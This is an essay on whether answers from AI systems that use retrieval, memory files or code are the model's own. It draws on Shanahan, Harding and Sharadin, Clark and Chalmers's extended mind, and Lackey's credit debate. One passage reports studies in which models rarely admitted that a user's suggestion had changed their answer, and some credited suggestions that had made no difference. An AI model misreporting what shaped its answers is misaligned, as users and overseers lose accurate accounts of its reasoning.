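# When an AI model answers with notes, retrieval or tools: is the answer its own?

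## What it means to call an answer the model's own

An AI language model is a trained network that turns input text into output text. In the products people use, it rarely works alone. Software around the model may fetch web pages, keep notes between conversations or run programs that the model writes, and the answer can depend on any of these. People still say that "the model" knew the answer. This is sometimes shorthand for something else, and anyone who tests these products has to work out when.

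Take a question with a checkable answer. How many days passed between 13 August 1961, when East Germany began building the Berlin Wall, and 9 November 1989, when the Wall opened? The answer is 10,315, and there are at least four ways to get there:

1. From the weights. These are the numbers that training sets inside the network, and they hold whatever the model has learned. The model has only the question in front of it and gives the figure.
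2. From a retrieved page. The software searches the web, finds an article that contains the figure and places the article's text before the model, which repeats it.
3. From a note. Last week the model worked out the figure and saved it to a file, and today the software loads the file.
4. By running code. The model writes two lines of Python that subtract one date from the other. A separate program runs them and returns the result.

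The user sees the same number each time. The page, the note or the result of the code can affect the answer only if its text enters the context window, the limited stretch of text that a model can take into account at one time. The page, the note and the program that runs Python are aids, meaning things outside the weights that help produce an answer. The software that does the searching, saving and loading is the harness (called a "scaffold" in some papers), and the model, harness and aids together make up the system. In the textbook *Agentic Large Language Models*, Van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues (2026) describe an agentic model, one that can act as well as talk, as a language model plus a harness. They compare the context window to working memory, the weights to long-term knowledge that only further training can change, and the harness's storage to a notebook. The last comparison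 raises an older dispute about whether a notebook can be part of someone's memory.

### Three questions in one phrase

"Its own" runs together a question about causes, a question about prediction and a question about credit.

The causal question is which thing produced the answer. A log of the session can't settle this, because it records only that a tool ran. *With Tools or Because of Tools?* (2026), a study of agents that work with images, used a second model to label each tool call as novel, confirmatory or irrelevant, according to the information the call added. That model was told to use "novel" sparingly, because many calls only restate or redisplay what the agent already had. In the Berlin case, too, the model may have had 10,315 from the start and run the code as a check. When aids do contribute, Wu (2026), in *Map Users and Mapmakers*, separates those that supply a finished result,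 those that preserve a result the model produced, and those that carry out part of the inference. The page, the note and the code are examples of these three kinds, in that order.

Prediction concerns what an answer tells us about how the model will answer without the aid. Zhou, Sang and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Did the Model Use That?* They gave a model a question along with outside information that pointed to an answer, then asked the question four more times without the information. When the model gave the suggested answer with the information present, the information counted as influential if that answer appeared at most once in the four tries without it, and not influential if it appeared at least three times. Cases where it appeared twice went unscored. By this test, a page doesn't count as influential if the model copies a figure from it but would have produced the same figure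 unaided. That is the right result for predicting what the model will say without the page, but it doesn't establish where the original answer came from.

Asking a model what influenced its answer is not very reliable. Zhou and colleagues tested eleven frontier models, and when a user's suggestion had changed the answer, nine of them acknowledged it in only 1–31% of cases. GPT-5 mini and GPT-5.5 acknowledged it more often (71% and 55%), but they also credited suggestions that had made no difference, in 65% and 23% of cases.

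Removing an aid can make a model's answers much worse. *Battery-Sim-Agent* (2026) describes an agent that estimates a battery's parameters over repeated rounds. With the full harness, the model Qwen2.5-32B ended with an average error of 3.33%. Without the memory of earlier rounds, its error was 32.94%. The memory alone does not explain the low error, because a smaller model of the same family had an error of 30.08% with the full harness, including the memory. Wu warns against concluding from a failure without memory that the ability came from the memory, since the failure may only mean that the model has lost a condition it needs for using an ability it has.

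Calling an answer the model's own can also mean giving the model credit for it. If the figure came from a page, most of the credit presumably belongs to whoever did the counting for the page. Credit is harder to assign when the model works within a harness. In *AI4AI at Test-Time* (2026), capable models wrote harnesses for a weaker one, GPT-5.4-mini, and its score rose in all 72 runs, by 0.275 on average. The best harness raised it by 0.423, to 0.912. According to the paper, the builder does the structural reasoning once and the weaker model handles the remaining cases. GPT-5.4-mini did in some sense produce those answers, but it would be odd to credit it with the whole gain.

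The note in the Berlin example shows how much the three can differ. Today's figure came from a file. The model could probably produce it again without the file, since it worked the figure out last week. Any credit belongs to that earlier work rather than to reading the file today.

### The bare model and the system around it

In *Talking About Large Language Models*, Shanahan (2022) distinguishes two things called a "language model". One is the "bare-bones" model, which is just the network's architecture and trained parameters. Given a sequence of text, it returns probabilities for what comes next. The other is the product built around it, such as a chatbot, which has to manage turns in a conversation and get the network to produce conversation-like output.

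Shanahan's example is a chatbot that correctly answers that Burundi lies south of Rwanda. The bare model inside it doesn't "really" know this, Shanahan argued, because at bottom it only predicts sequences and has no means of checking them against the world. It may "contain" the knowledge in the way an encyclopedia does, but someone who remarks that Wikipedia *knew* where Burundi was is using a figure of speech. It at least makes sense to ask whether the whole chatbot has beliefs, though for a simple one Shanahan's answer was still no. There would be a better case for ascribing beliefs to a system that regularly consulted a trustworthy website, but only to the system as a whole, because the network inside would have no more access to the world than before.

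Shanahan (2024) explained in *Still "Talking About Large Language Models"* that the earlier argument concerned when a word like "belief" is appropriate and made no metaphysical claim about what these systems are. Some readers had taken it for reductionism, the view that a chatbot is just a next-word predictor and so cannot have beliefs, and Shanahan rejected that reading. The later paper orders systems by how much caution the word "belief" needs, from most to least: the bare model, the simple chatbot, models that also take in images, systems that can act (for instance by retrieving web pages or running Python), and systems with a physical or virtual body.

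For the Berlin question, this means that retrieval and code make it more fitting to talk about belief, but that talk is then about the whole system rather than the network. Of the four answers, the one from the weights comes closest to being the bare model's own, but even that answer needs a loop to pick words one after another from the model's probabilities.

### When a model can do something

Shanahan's distinction specifies which thing we are talking about, but it doesn't provide a test for whether that thing has a given ability. Harding and Sharadin (2024) offer such a test in *What is it for a Machine Learning Model to Have a Capability?*, adapting it from the philosophy of human abilities.

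Harding and Sharadin identify the model with the core function, which takes in a list of tokens (words or pieces of words) and returns a score for every possible next token. They count everything else as background conditions, including the program that cuts text into tokens, the rule for picking a token from the scores, the wording of the prompt, content filters, retrieval and the running of code. They regard this boundary as largely a convention, and defend it on the ground that testers vary these things while treating the model as the same. They call the resulting rule the fixed point perspective: a feature of the surroundings counts as part of the model to the extent that all evaluations of the model hold it fixed.

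Most practitioners probably work with a simple account of ability, on which a model can do X if there are some background conditions in which it reliably does X. This account rightly allows for abilities that a bad prompt hides, just as someone who can tell Ming vases from forgeries keeps that skill in poor light. But it also counts coincidences as abilities. If a model is told to output 57 whatever the question and is then asked for 23 + 34, it gives the correct answer without doing the addition.

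Harding and Sharadin hold, in short, that a model can do X if it would reliably succeed when it "tried". Their full definition assumes a way of testing X, which consists of a supply of questions and a standard for success. The model can do X if and only if there are some background conditions under which, reliably across the questions, its output succeeds at X whenever aiming at X is the best explanation of that output.

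"Trying" here involves no will or intention. It is a claim about what explains an output, and they propose a behavioural test for it:

- Change something in the input that matters to X, and the output should change. With 24 in place of 23, a model that is adding should move from 57 to 58.
- Change something that doesn't matter to X, and the output should stay put. "What is the sum of 23 and 34?" should still get 57.

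The model told to output 57 fails the first check, because repeating explains its output better than adding does. An output can also pass both checks and be wrong. This must be possible, because otherwise trying would be the same as succeeding.

"Reliably" means across a range of suitable questions. A program that picks tokens at random will occasionally print a correct sum, but that doesn't show it can add. The required success rate varies with the ability, and for hate speech a single success may be cause for concern. In practice, a tester would run many questions under several sets of background conditions, discard the outputs that were not attempts, and look for a set of conditions under which the model reliably succeeds on the rest. If the tester has to discard nearly all the outputs, little evidence remains.

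To test whether a model has a general ability to do X, the tester holds fixed the network and the way of testing X. The background conditions can vary, and the model needs to succeed under only one set of them. Harding and Sharadin also allow for a narrower, deployment-specific ability. To test for that, the tester also holds fixed whatever the developer has fixed in the product, which often leaves only the prompt to vary. In their example, a content filter catches every harmful output, so the model and filter together lack the harmful ability, but the model alone still has it.

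The account has weaknesses, some of which they raise themselves. A behavioural test can't separate two abilities that look alike under all conditions, so in some cases we would have to look inside the network. Another problem is a model that safety training has left unable even to attempt hate speech. "If it tried, it would succeed" might still be true of this model, though most people would say it had lost the ability. They mention a possible amendment, which requires that some action practically available to the model would bring about X, and they are unsure whether the original conditional has a definite truth value in such a case.

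### The four answers under this test

Start with the weights. Move the second date from 9 to 10 November 1989 and ask again. A model that counts days should now give 10,316. One that picked up the figure from articles about the Wall may well repeat 10,315, in which case it was recalling a fact and its correct first answer was no evidence that it can count days. (In a product where people only ever asked about famous dates, recall might be all the ability anyone needed.)

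Harding and Sharadin foresee cases where a model succeeds by repeating what the prompt contains, and they rely on the "trying" condition to exclude them, but the condition can miss a model that copies from retrieved pages. If the date in the question changes and the retrieved page stays the same, a model that copies will give the old number, so the condition excludes it. But if the software searches again for every question and finds a date calculator, the answer will change with the dates and stay the same when only the wording changes. The model then counts as trying to count days, even though it is still copying.

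The difficulty is clear when the background conditions include a Python interpreter. The answers then track the dates and are nearly always right. One good set of conditions is enough, so the account implies that the model, meaning the bare network, can count days. The account is lopsided because an aid can add an ability but a filter can't take one away, since there are other conditions without the filter.

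One way to resist this conclusion is to treat the scaffolding as creating a new model. Harding and Sharadin say this seems right when the scaffolding becomes especially complex, but they set no threshold, and a single call to Python is hardly complex. Another way is to describe the ability more narrowly and say that the network can write a program that returns the number of days, whichever machine does the subtraction. This seems the better response, but it won't satisfy someone who wanted to know whether the model can count days without the program.

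If the note holds only the figure, it works like the page. If it holds a method (count the years, add the leap days), the answer will again change with the dates. In both cases, the model may have used the ability when it wrote the note last week. Wu asks that any claim about a capacity specify what has the capacity, the time, the family of tasks, the inputs and the resources. "This model, last week, given two dates and no tools, could count days" is specific enough to check, but "The model knows how long the Wall stood" needs more of these details before anyone can check it.

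Other definitions draw the boundary differently. *Foundational Challenges in Assuring Alignment and Safety of Large Language Models* (2024) describes two. The first ties a capability to a stated domain of inputs, so pairs of dates with a helpful page attached are a different domain from pairs of dates alone. Under the second, stricter definition, a model can add if some circuit inside the network can perform addition, whether or not the circuit is active. The Python interpreter then never counts as part of the model's ability, however well the system performs.

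### Who needs to know

Whether an answer is the model's own matters to people who compare models. Harding and Sharadin argue that identical conditions are not automatically fair, since a prompt that suits one model can make another perform worse, and that each model should get the conditions in which it does best. If so, someone has to decide whether those conditions may include a search engine. People who judge risk worry instead that a model that fails at something dangerous on its own may manage it once a user adds tools.

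For ordinary users, what matters is whether the model will have the aid when they use it. Trott, in *Language models vs. "LLM-equipped software tools"*, uses the example of someone who wants a language model as a maths tutor. A model connected to a calculator will probably get more sums right than a similar model without one, so "language models can do arithmetic" is under-specified at best. If the good results came from a model with a calculator but students use one without it, their tutor will be worse than the results suggested.

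## Otto's notebook: when a store outside the head counts as memory

In *The extended mind*, the philosophers Clark and Chalmers (1998) argued that a notebook can hold some of its owner's beliefs in much the way a brain does. They were writing about people, but their argument depends on what a store does, not what it is made of, so it may also cover a file that an AI model writes for itself. If it does, a model that finds an answer in its notes is remembering the answer rather than looking it up.

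### Tetris and the parity principle

Clark and Chalmers begin with the computer game Tetris, in which players fit falling shapes into gaps. A player can turn a shape in the imagination or press a button that turns it on the screen. The cognitive scientists David Kirsh and Paul Maglio had calculated that turning a shape with the button takes about 300 milliseconds, including the time to select the button, and that turning it mentally takes about 1,000. They also found that players often press the button to find out whether a shape fits, which replaces some of the mental rotation they would otherwise do.

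A player might instead have a brain implant that rotates the image as fast as the game does. Using the implant seems to count as thinking. The button performs the same operation, and the only obvious difference is that it sits outside the skull. This leads to the parity principle: a process outside the head counts as thinking if it would count as thinking inside the head.

The philosopher Brie Gertler points out that the argument has two parts. One concerns processing, such as rotating a shape or using a calculator. The other, more contentious part concerns particular beliefs, and it is the part that matters for notes and files.

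### Inga and Otto

Inga hears about an exhibition at the Museum of Modern Art in New York, recalls that the museum is on 53rd Street and walks there. Otto has Alzheimer's disease and carries a notebook everywhere. He writes down what he learns and looks it up when he needs it. When he hears about the same exhibition, he finds the address in the notebook and walks there too.

The argument runs as follows:

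1. Inga believed that the museum was on 53rd Street even before she thought about it. Most of anyone's beliefs are like this, stored but not currently in mind.
2. Stored information counts as a belief because of the role it plays. It is there when the person needs it, and together with the person's desires it guides action.
3. The entry in Otto's notebook plays this role for Otto.
4. The entry is outside Otto's body, but that alone can't disqualify it, because whether a belief can be outside the body is the question at issue.
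5. So Otto also believed that the museum was on 53rd Street before he opened the notebook, and part of that belief was on paper.

Many people resist step 3. They say Otto believed only that the address was in the notebook, and came to believe it was 53rd Street when he read the entry. Clark, in *Memento's Revenge*, calls this reply the "Otto 2-step". But we could describe Inga in the same way, by saying she believed only that her memory held the address, and formed a belief about the street when she consulted it. Nobody does, because the extra step explains nothing. The same is true of Otto, who after long practice uses the notebook with as little thought as Inga gives to her memory.

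Some evidence suggests that the extra step can be real. Wheeler's *Knowledge, Credit, and the Extended Mind, or what Calvisius Sabinus got Right* describes experiments by Sparrow and colleagues (2011) in which people typed forty trivia statements into a computer. Those who thought the computer would delete the statements later recalled more of them than those who thought it would save them. A further experiment suggested that people remember where a statement is saved when they haven't remembered the statement itself, so they seem to have a separate belief about the store. But a folder on a laboratory computer isn't something they have relied on for years, so the experiments are weak evidence about Otto.

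Clark and Chalmers add a Twin Otto, identical to Otto from the skin inwards, whose notebook wrongly gives the address as 51st Street, so he walks there. They conclude that the two men have different beliefs, although their brains are the same, and that Otto himself is a system made up of a body and a notebook.

If the argument is right, Otto together with his notebook has the belief, but it doesn't follow that his brain stores the address. Applied to a model with a memory file, the argument would show at most that the model and file together remember, not that the model alone does.

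### The conditions on the notebook

Not everything that a person can look up is a belief. Clark and Chalmers list four features that make Otto's case a clear one:

- Otto uses the notebook constantly. When it might be relevant, he rarely acts without consulting it.
- The information is directly available, without difficulty.
- Otto automatically endorses what he finds there.
- Otto consciously endorsed the information at some point in the past, and it is in the notebook for that reason.

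Clark and Chalmers doubt whether the last condition, past endorsement, is necessary. People may acquire beliefs through subliminal perception or memory tampering without ever endorsing them. The condition also makes a person's history part of what it is to have a belief, which not everyone will accept. Clark later gave only the first three conditions and explained automatic endorsement a little further, saying that the person should trust the information about as much as a clear memory and should not usually scrutinise it.

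Otto doesn't need perfect access to his notebook. He doesn't have it in the shower, but Inga can't consult her memory while she sleeps either, and she still has her beliefs. The fewer of these features a case has, the less well the word "belief" fits it, and Clark and Chalmers accept that some cases in between have no definite answer.

### Is the notebook part of the mind or only connected to it?

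Adams and Aizawa open *Defending the Bounds of Cognition* with a joke in which a pencil thinks that 2 + 2 = 4 because it is coupled to a mathematician. They accuse defenders of the extended mind of a "coupling-constitution fallacy", which is inferring that a thing is part of a mind from its close interaction with one. Neurons make muscles contract, but they aren't part of the muscles.

In their view, an account of what makes a process cognitive is missing. They propose that cognition consists of certain kinds of causal process that involve "non-derived content". The ink in Otto's notebook means 53rd Street only because people have agreed on what such marks mean, whereas brain states have their meaning without any agreement. They add that human memory follows regularities of its own. For example, people recall the first and last items of a list best, and there is no reason to expect this of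 notebooks.

The charge of fallacy doesn't seem to apply to the argument about Otto. Steps 2 and 3 rest on the role of the entry, and its close connection to Otto matters only because it couldn't play that role otherwise. In *Cognitive Spread*, Zed Adams and Maher also deny that the main argument commits the fallacy, though they think it must add the condition that the system as a whole takes responsibility for the meanings it handles. In *Coupling, Constitution and the Cognitive Kind*, his reply to Fred Adams and Aizawa, Clark attributes much of the quarrel to failures of communication on both sides.

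On content, Clark imagines Martians whose brains store pictures of printed words and read them later. We would surely call this memory, even though the words have their meaning by convention. On the regularities, Clark suspects that processes within the brain differ from one another as much as they differ from notebook use, and he thinks it is a scientific question whether one theory can cover both. Adams and Aizawa reply that, on the evidence so far, brains process information differently from the tools people use.

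The disagreement is about step 2. People who think a belief is whatever plays the right role will find it hard to exclude the notebook, while those who think a belief also needs the right kind of inner process will exclude it. In *Where is my mind*, published in the London Review of Books, Jerry Fodor complained that Clark and Chalmers optimistically put the burden of explanation on their opponents by asking them to find a relevant difference between Otto and Inga.

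### Phones, the web and cognitive bloat

If a notebook can store someone's beliefs, a phone presumably can too, and a phone gives access to the web. Someone who always carries a phone would then believe millions of things they have never read. Philosophers call this problem cognitive bloat.

The conditions are meant to keep too many outside stores from counting as memory. Clark and Chalmers think the internet will usually fail several of them, unless a person is unusually reliant on computers, skilled with them and trusting of them. Certain files on someone's own computer may pass. Clark rules out a book in a home library. He also rules out Google on a phone, because people don't automatically endorse what a search returns.

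Oddly, someone who believes every search result comes closer to meeting the conditions than someone who checks, so being credulous makes a person's mind larger. The condition about past endorsement would prevent this, since nobody has endorsed a page they have never seen. But Clark and Chalmers doubted that condition, and Clark left it out. For anyone worried about bloat, keeping it seems the better choice, even though it excludes some beliefs that people picked up without noticing.

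### Rupert's stable system

Rupert (2004), in *Challenges to the Hypothesis of Extended Cognition*, contrasts the extended view with a more modest one, on which thinking happens inside the organism but depends very heavily on its surroundings. Suppose you want to talk to your best friend, who is the only other living thing in the room. You can find her by looking quickly for signs of life, without a detailed inner picture of the room. The room makes the task easier without becoming part of your mind. Rupert also argues that something isn't part of cognition just because we have to know about it to understand cognition. We need to know about the German economy of the 1920s to understand Germany's invasion of Poland, but that economy was not part of the invasion.

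Rupert thinks we should prefer the modest view if it explains as much as the extended one, because it requires less revision of what we already accept. He says a mind is the stable, integrated system that persists across tasks. That would include Otto's brain, which takes part in everything he does, but not the Tetris button, which is used only in Tetris.

Clark and Chalmers had considered a similar idea, the Naked Mind, which is the set of abilities a person can bring to any task anywhere. They agreed that this set is worth studying, but thought its appeal came from reliability, which outside objects can also have, such as a slide rule that an engineer carries everywhere. They would also deny that the modest view is simpler, because on that view, every explanation of what Otto does has to include the notebook.

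Rupert's account handles the button well but is less conclusive about the notebook, which Otto carries everywhere and uses for most of what he does.

### Three stores for a model

Suppose a shop uses an AI assistant that has a memory file the model wrote in earlier sessions, access to the shop's order database, and open web search. How far each of these counts as memory depends partly on the harness, and the table assumes a common setup.

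| Condition | Memory file the model wrote | Company database | Open web search |
|---|---|---|---|
| Constantly used | Yes, if the harness loads it in every session | Yes for questions about orders, if the harness requires a query | Only when the model decides to search |
| Directly available | Yes, the text is already in the context window | Mostly, but the model has to write a correct query | Less so, because the model has to choose search terms and then pages |
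| Automatically endorsed | Probably, unless the weights suggest a different answer | Probably, if the developer's instructions tell the model to rely on it | Not if the model compares sources |
| Endorsed in the past | Yes, if writing something down as true counts as endorsing it | No, employees entered the records | No |

The memory file comes closest to Otto's notebook, but Otto opens his notebook himself, while the harness often selects text from the file and gives it to the model. *Externalization in LLM Agents* (2026) describes this as turning recall into recognition, because the model only has to recognise and use the relevant history it receives instead of producing it. The harness stores the history, keeps it current and selects what is relevant, and the model interprets it. Rupert could accept all of this and still regard the file as equipment that the mind uses, not as part of the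 mind.

Whether the database counts as the assistant's memory depends largely on the doubtful fourth condition. Clark and Chalmers allow that a secretary or an accountant might hold some of a person's beliefs, so records written by employees may still count. But if they do, a record that someone adds overnight becomes one of the assistant's beliefs before the assistant has used it. Clark and Chalmers raise a similar puzzle about someone tampering with Otto's notebook, and leave it open.

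Web search fails Clark and Chalmers's test for memory when a careful assistant uses it. It comes closer to passing if the harness runs a search for every question and the model repeats the first result, because this assistant is as reliant and trusting as the unusual person for whom they made an exception. Yet few people would say that the whole web had become the assistant's memory. This is the problem of bloat again, and it is worse for AI because a developer can build that degree of trust into the product.

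### Where the analogy breaks

The argument that Otto has a belief depends on his being enough like Inga, who everyone agrees has one. In an AI model, the counterpart to Inga is an answer from the weights, and people dispute whether that expresses a belief, as Shanahan's doubts about the bare model showed. Without an agreed case of belief in the weights, parity shows at most that weights and notes deserve the same treatment, and perhaps neither holds beliefs. On Adams and Aizawa's view, a network with no non-derived content would have no mind for a file to be part of.

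Otto also has desires, habits and presumably some old memories that don't depend on his notebook. A model starting a new session has general knowledge and tendencies in its weights but no record of earlier sessions. It may have no core self for a stored file to extend, in which case the file would be its only personal past. Clark and Chalmers warn that if we leave stored beliefs out of the self, it shrinks to a bundle of current states. That description is implausible for a person but might be fair for a model without its file.

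A company can run thousands of copies of one model at once, which causes more trouble. By the reasoning about Twin Otto, two copies with different files have different beliefs. If Otto and Twin Otto swapped notebooks, each would be reading entries he had never endorsed, so the fourth condition would fail. But if the two copies swapped files, each would be reading notes written by a network identical to itself, as a model does whenever it reads its own file in a later session. The condition therefore can't distinguish a model's own notebook from a borrowed one unless we add a requirement about which session wrote the notes. It is also unclear whether an entry in a file shared by a thousand copies is one belief or a thousand.

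Rupert's account has difficulties here too. Otto can replace a lost notebook but not his brain, so his brain is clearly the part that persists. But a developer can replace the model with a newer one and keep the file and the harness. The file is the stable part if we follow one customer's assistant through such an upgrade, while the weights are the stable part if we follow one model across many customers.

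### Speed as the threshold

In *Memory in the Loop*, Khan and Lipizzi (2026) treat constant use and direct availability as an engineering requirement on access time. A lookup should be so fast compared with a step of reasoning that it doesn't interrupt the step. A store inside the same running program answers in about 100 microseconds, while one reached over a network takes about 100 milliseconds, a thousand times longer. They regard the network store as an outside service. The faster store is eligible to be working memory, the information an agent keeps at hand during a task, and in their view it becomes working memory when the harness is built to consult it.

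They calculate how many lookups an agent can afford in each step:

maximum lookups per step = β/(1 − β) × r/c

Here β is the share of total time that memory may take up, r is the time for one step of reasoning and c is the time for one lookup. With β at 10% and r at one second, their fastest arrangement allows about 953 lookups per step. A cloud store allows 0.36, or about one lookup every three steps. (This assumes that the system also uses a network service to convert each query into numbers for searching by meaning.)

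In a test of whether the memory store's speed affects results, GPT-5-nano and GPT-5-mini sorted 24 security alerts, half of which were reworded duplicates of earlier ones. The models could see only their last four exchanges. Before each investigation, a program checked the store for a matching earlier case, but it had only 100 milliseconds per turn for lookups. With the fast store, the agents repeated none of the 12 duplicate investigations. With a delay of 30 milliseconds per lookup, they repeated about 4. With a delay of 110 milliseconds, which was too long for even one lookup, they repeated 7.2 on average.

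Speed changed the outcome only because of the time limit, since the slow store would have returned the same answers. When Khan and Lipizzi also tried loading the store's contents once at the start of each turn, the two models repeated only 0.6 and 0.4 investigations on average, which was statistically indistinguishable from the result with the fast store. For this task, at least, an agent could do nearly as well without fast access at every step.

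In another experiment, four models planned a trip with a user who stated five requirements early on, and the requirements then dropped out of view. Without any aid the models recalled none of them. With a fast store they recalled between 3.6 and 4.8 on average. They had saved up to 17 items but read the store only once per run, eight items at a time, and every failure involved a requirement that was in the store and not among those eight. Khan and Lipizzi conclude that speed is not enough, because endorsement depends on how the harness is built. They don't claim that the store in this experiment was part of working memory, and make that claim only for the program that checked every alert. (Khan develops the fast store that they tested.)

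None of this shows that a fast store is part of a mind, and Khan and Lipizzi concede to Adams and Aizawa that no measurement of speed could. Their claim depends on the view that role is what matters. Even on that view, the threshold is a doubtful reading of Clark and Chalmers, who considered the speed of access and dismissed it. They imagined Inga's friend Lucy, whose memory is poorly connected to the rest of her brain, and said she still believes the museum is on 53rd Street as long as she can get at the information. Otto's notebook takes seconds to consult, so it fails the new test by a wide margin. Khan and Lipizzi accept this and call the notebook long-term memory. Their threshold therefore separates working memory from other kinds, and a slow store could still be memory.

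### The Library Theorem

*The Library Theorem* (Mainen, 2026) is about how a store is organised. Suppose a store has N pages and the model can read one at a time. Without an index, the model reads (N + 1)/2 pages on average to find the one it needs, and N at most. With an index that branches b ways at each level, it needs at most ⌈log_b N⌉ + 1 reads, where the brackets mean rounding up. For 500 pages and ten branches, that is at most 4 reads, compared with an average of about 250 without the index. If the model adds a page at every step of a task, the total number of reads over T steps grows roughly as T² without an index and as T log T with one.

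Mainen tested this by asking GPT-4o-mini to find random strings among up to 500 items, listed ten to a page. At 500 items, the model typically read 21 pages without an index and 1 page with an index. When Mainen shuffled the index so that it pointed to the wrong pages, accuracy fell from 94% to 58%, so the model was relying on the index.

The results were different when the pages held encyclopedia facts that the model had probably learned in training. With a two-level index, accuracy was 90% for 100 items but 27% for 200. In most of the 200-item runs, the model used up its text allowance without opening any pages of facts. Mainen concludes that it was generating answers from its weights instead of following the index. Familiar content can't be the whole explanation, though, because the same model got 100% on the same kind of facts at 200 items with a one-level index. Mainen tested the newer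 GPT-5.4 only on random strings, and it may not have this problem.

Mainen concludes from this that a model with an indexed store is a different cognitive system from the model alone, but only if it consults the store and treats it as authoritative. If the model skips the store because it "already knows" the answer, it is working from its weights, and the store does not extend its cognition. This condition is close to Clark and Chalmers's requirements of constant use and automatic endorsement.

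The theorem proves that a well-organised store can save an enormous amount of reading, which Rupert could accept without agreeing that the store is part of the mind. The condition about bypassing is more useful for deciding where a particular answer came from, because a tester can check it in the way Twin Otto suggests. If the model has a note that the Berlin Wall stood for 10,315 days, the tester can change the figure to 10,316 and ask the question again in a new session. If the answer changes with the note, the system relied on the note. If the model still gives 10,315, it got the figure some other way, and whether the file counts as memory doesn't matter for that answer.

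## A visitor given directions: whose achievement a borrowed answer is

Changing a note and asking again shows whether a model relied on the note, but not how much credit the model deserves for a correct answer. Philosophers have debated the same question about people, who get most of what they know from others. The debate starts from the view that knowing something partly consists in deserving credit for getting it right.

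### Getting it right through ability

On this view, to know something is to believe the truth because of your own ability. Ernest Sosa says a belief is knowledge when it is correct because the believer exercised a competence in suitable conditions. John Greco says that when we call someone a knower, we credit them with getting it right. They earn the credit if their reliable faculties are the most salient part of the explanation of why they believe the truth. Lackey (2008), in *Knowledge and credit*, illustrates the idea with basketball before attacking it. When the professional player Allen Iverson makes a three-point shot, he succeeds through skill, whereas Lackey would make the same shot only by luck.

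The view explains why a lucky guess isn't knowledge. It also explains why knowledge is missing in the cases that Edmund Gettier made famous in 1963, in which someone has good reasons for a belief that is true only by luck. In one version, Anya has strong evidence that her colleague Nogot owns a Ford, and she concludes that someone in the office owns a Ford. Nogot has been driving his sister's car and has forged the sale papers, but another colleague, Havit, happens to own a Ford. Anya's belief is true because of Havit's car, which played no part in her reasoning. Finally, the view explains why we value knowledge more than a belief that merely turns out to be true, since we value a skilful shot more than a lucky one.

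### Morris and the passer-by

Lackey's counterexample is a visitor called Morris, who has just arrived at the train station in Chicago and wants to find the Sears Tower. He asks the first adult passer-by he sees, who has lived in Chicago all her life and tells him that the tower is two blocks east. Morris believes her at once. Lackey says that Morris now knows where the tower is. But he is right because the passer-by knows the city, and his own abilities contribute little. If so, people can know things without deserving credit for them, and the credit view is false.

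Wayne Riggs, who defends the credit view, replies that Morris doesn't know, because believing whatever a random stranger says is terrible practice. Lackey answers that Morris is less passive than that. He wouldn't have believed someone who was obviously drunk, or who said the tower was in France, and he has some general idea of how reliable people are when they give directions. If knowledge took much more than this, we would have far less of it. For example, you couldn't tell if the woman in the next seat on a plane were lying when she said her name was Amanda, and a pupil new to American history couldn't tell if the teacher had the dates of the wars slightly wrong.

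Greco argues that Morris does deserve credit, because learning from what people say requires reliably telling good sources from bad, and Morris's success depends on that ability. Lackey objects that Morris doesn't earn credit on either reading of this ability. If it is only the ability to tell sober people from drunk ones, Morris has it, but it barely explains why he is right about where the tower is. If it is the ability to pick out honest, well-informed people among ordinary-looking adults, he lacks it, because he would have asked a plausible liar just as readily.

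Greco also argued that credit can be shared. Someone else's performance, even an outstanding one, doesn't cancel your credit so long as your own efforts and abilities are "appropriately involved". But it is hard to say what "appropriately" means. Lackey compares Morris with Fiona, who looks out of a car window and correctly takes a building for a barn. It is the only real barn in an area full of fake barn fronts. Defenders of the credit view usually say that Fiona doesn't know it's a barn and gets no credit. Yet her eyesight does much more to explain her true belief than Morris's efforts do to explain his, so any standard of credit loose enough to include Morris will also include Fiona.

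Sosa accepts the looser standard. A quarterback gets partial credit for a touchdown pass because his team also contributed, and a hearer likewise gets partial credit for a correct belief that depends on a wider social competence. Sosa grants that Fiona has a basic kind of knowledge. Anya still has none, because her competence explains why she holds the belief but not why it is correct.

Lackey responded with a case like Anya's in which some credit is plainly due. Nolan sees what look like two sheep in a field. One is a goat in a Halloween costume, but a second real sheep is standing behind a rock. Nolan's eyesight deserves part of the credit for his true belief that there are two sheep in the field, but he doesn't know that there are two. A defender could reply that Nolan deserves full credit for half of his belief, while Morris deserves partial credit for all of his. To meet this objection,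 Lackey describes Isabella, a student who works for days on a proof while her roommate secretly deletes a negation sign one night and adds one the next. The changes cancel out and the conclusion is true. Lackey holds that Isabella doesn't know the result, even though she did most of the work on the whole proof.

Riggs (2009), in *Two problems of easy credit*, tries to defend the view by separating praise from attributability, which is whether a success is due to the person at all. Nobody would praise Morris, but Lackey's objection was mostly about what explains his success, so it isn't obvious that the distinction helps.

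Lackey's argument is a serious problem for any definition of knowledge in terms of credit. For borrowed answers, it means that "the model knew" and "the model deserves the credit" are separate claims, and evidence for one may not be evidence for the other.

### Truetemp and the hidden helper

Perhaps a knower needs only a fair share of the credit for getting something right. Pritchard (2010), in *Cognitive ability and the extended cognition thesis*, compares a strong condition on knowledge with a weak one. Both require a true belief from a reliable process that is "appropriately integrated" with the person's cognitive character, meaning the settled abilities and habits by which they form beliefs. Under the strong condition, someone knows if and only if their success is also *primarily* creditable to their own cognitive agency. Under the weak one, knowledge requires the success to be creditable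 to that agency *to a significant degree*. Pritchard prefers the weak condition, which allows a visitor like Morris to count as knowing, as long as the town isn't known for dishonest informants and the visitor wouldn't ask an obvious tourist or believe an obvious falsehood.

The best-known argument for requiring integration comes from a case in Keith Lehrer's book *Theory of Knowledge* (1990). A surgeon secretly puts a tiny device in the head of a man called Truetemp that measures the temperature and gives him accurate thoughts about it. Truetemp thinks that it is 104 degrees, accepts this without wondering why, and is right, as he nearly always is. Lehrer concluded that Truetemp doesn't know it is 104 degrees, because he has no idea that his thought is any more likely to be true than a guess.

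Pritchard's similar character, Temp, has a different problem. Temp reads a broken thermometer on the wall, and his beliefs are always true only because a hidden helper keeps adjusting the room's temperature to match the reading. Truetemp's implant does follow the temperature, but it has no connection with the rest of what he thinks, and if it started to fail on cold days, he would presumably go on believing it.

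Palermos uses two of Greco's examples in *Knowledge and Cognitive Integration* to explain what the connection has to be. In the first, a brain lesion reliably causes someone to believe they have a brain lesion. This isn't knowledge, because the belief arises in a way that is at odds with the rest of the person's thinking. In the second, a careless student picks the correct algorithm for a maths problem on a whim. This isn't knowledge either, because although the algorithm is reliable, the student could just as easily have picked a wrong one. A student who used the algorithm habitually would have a chance to notice when it failed. Palermos holds that people who care about the truth may trust an ability without having reasons to, provided they have no doubts about it and would notice if something went wrong.

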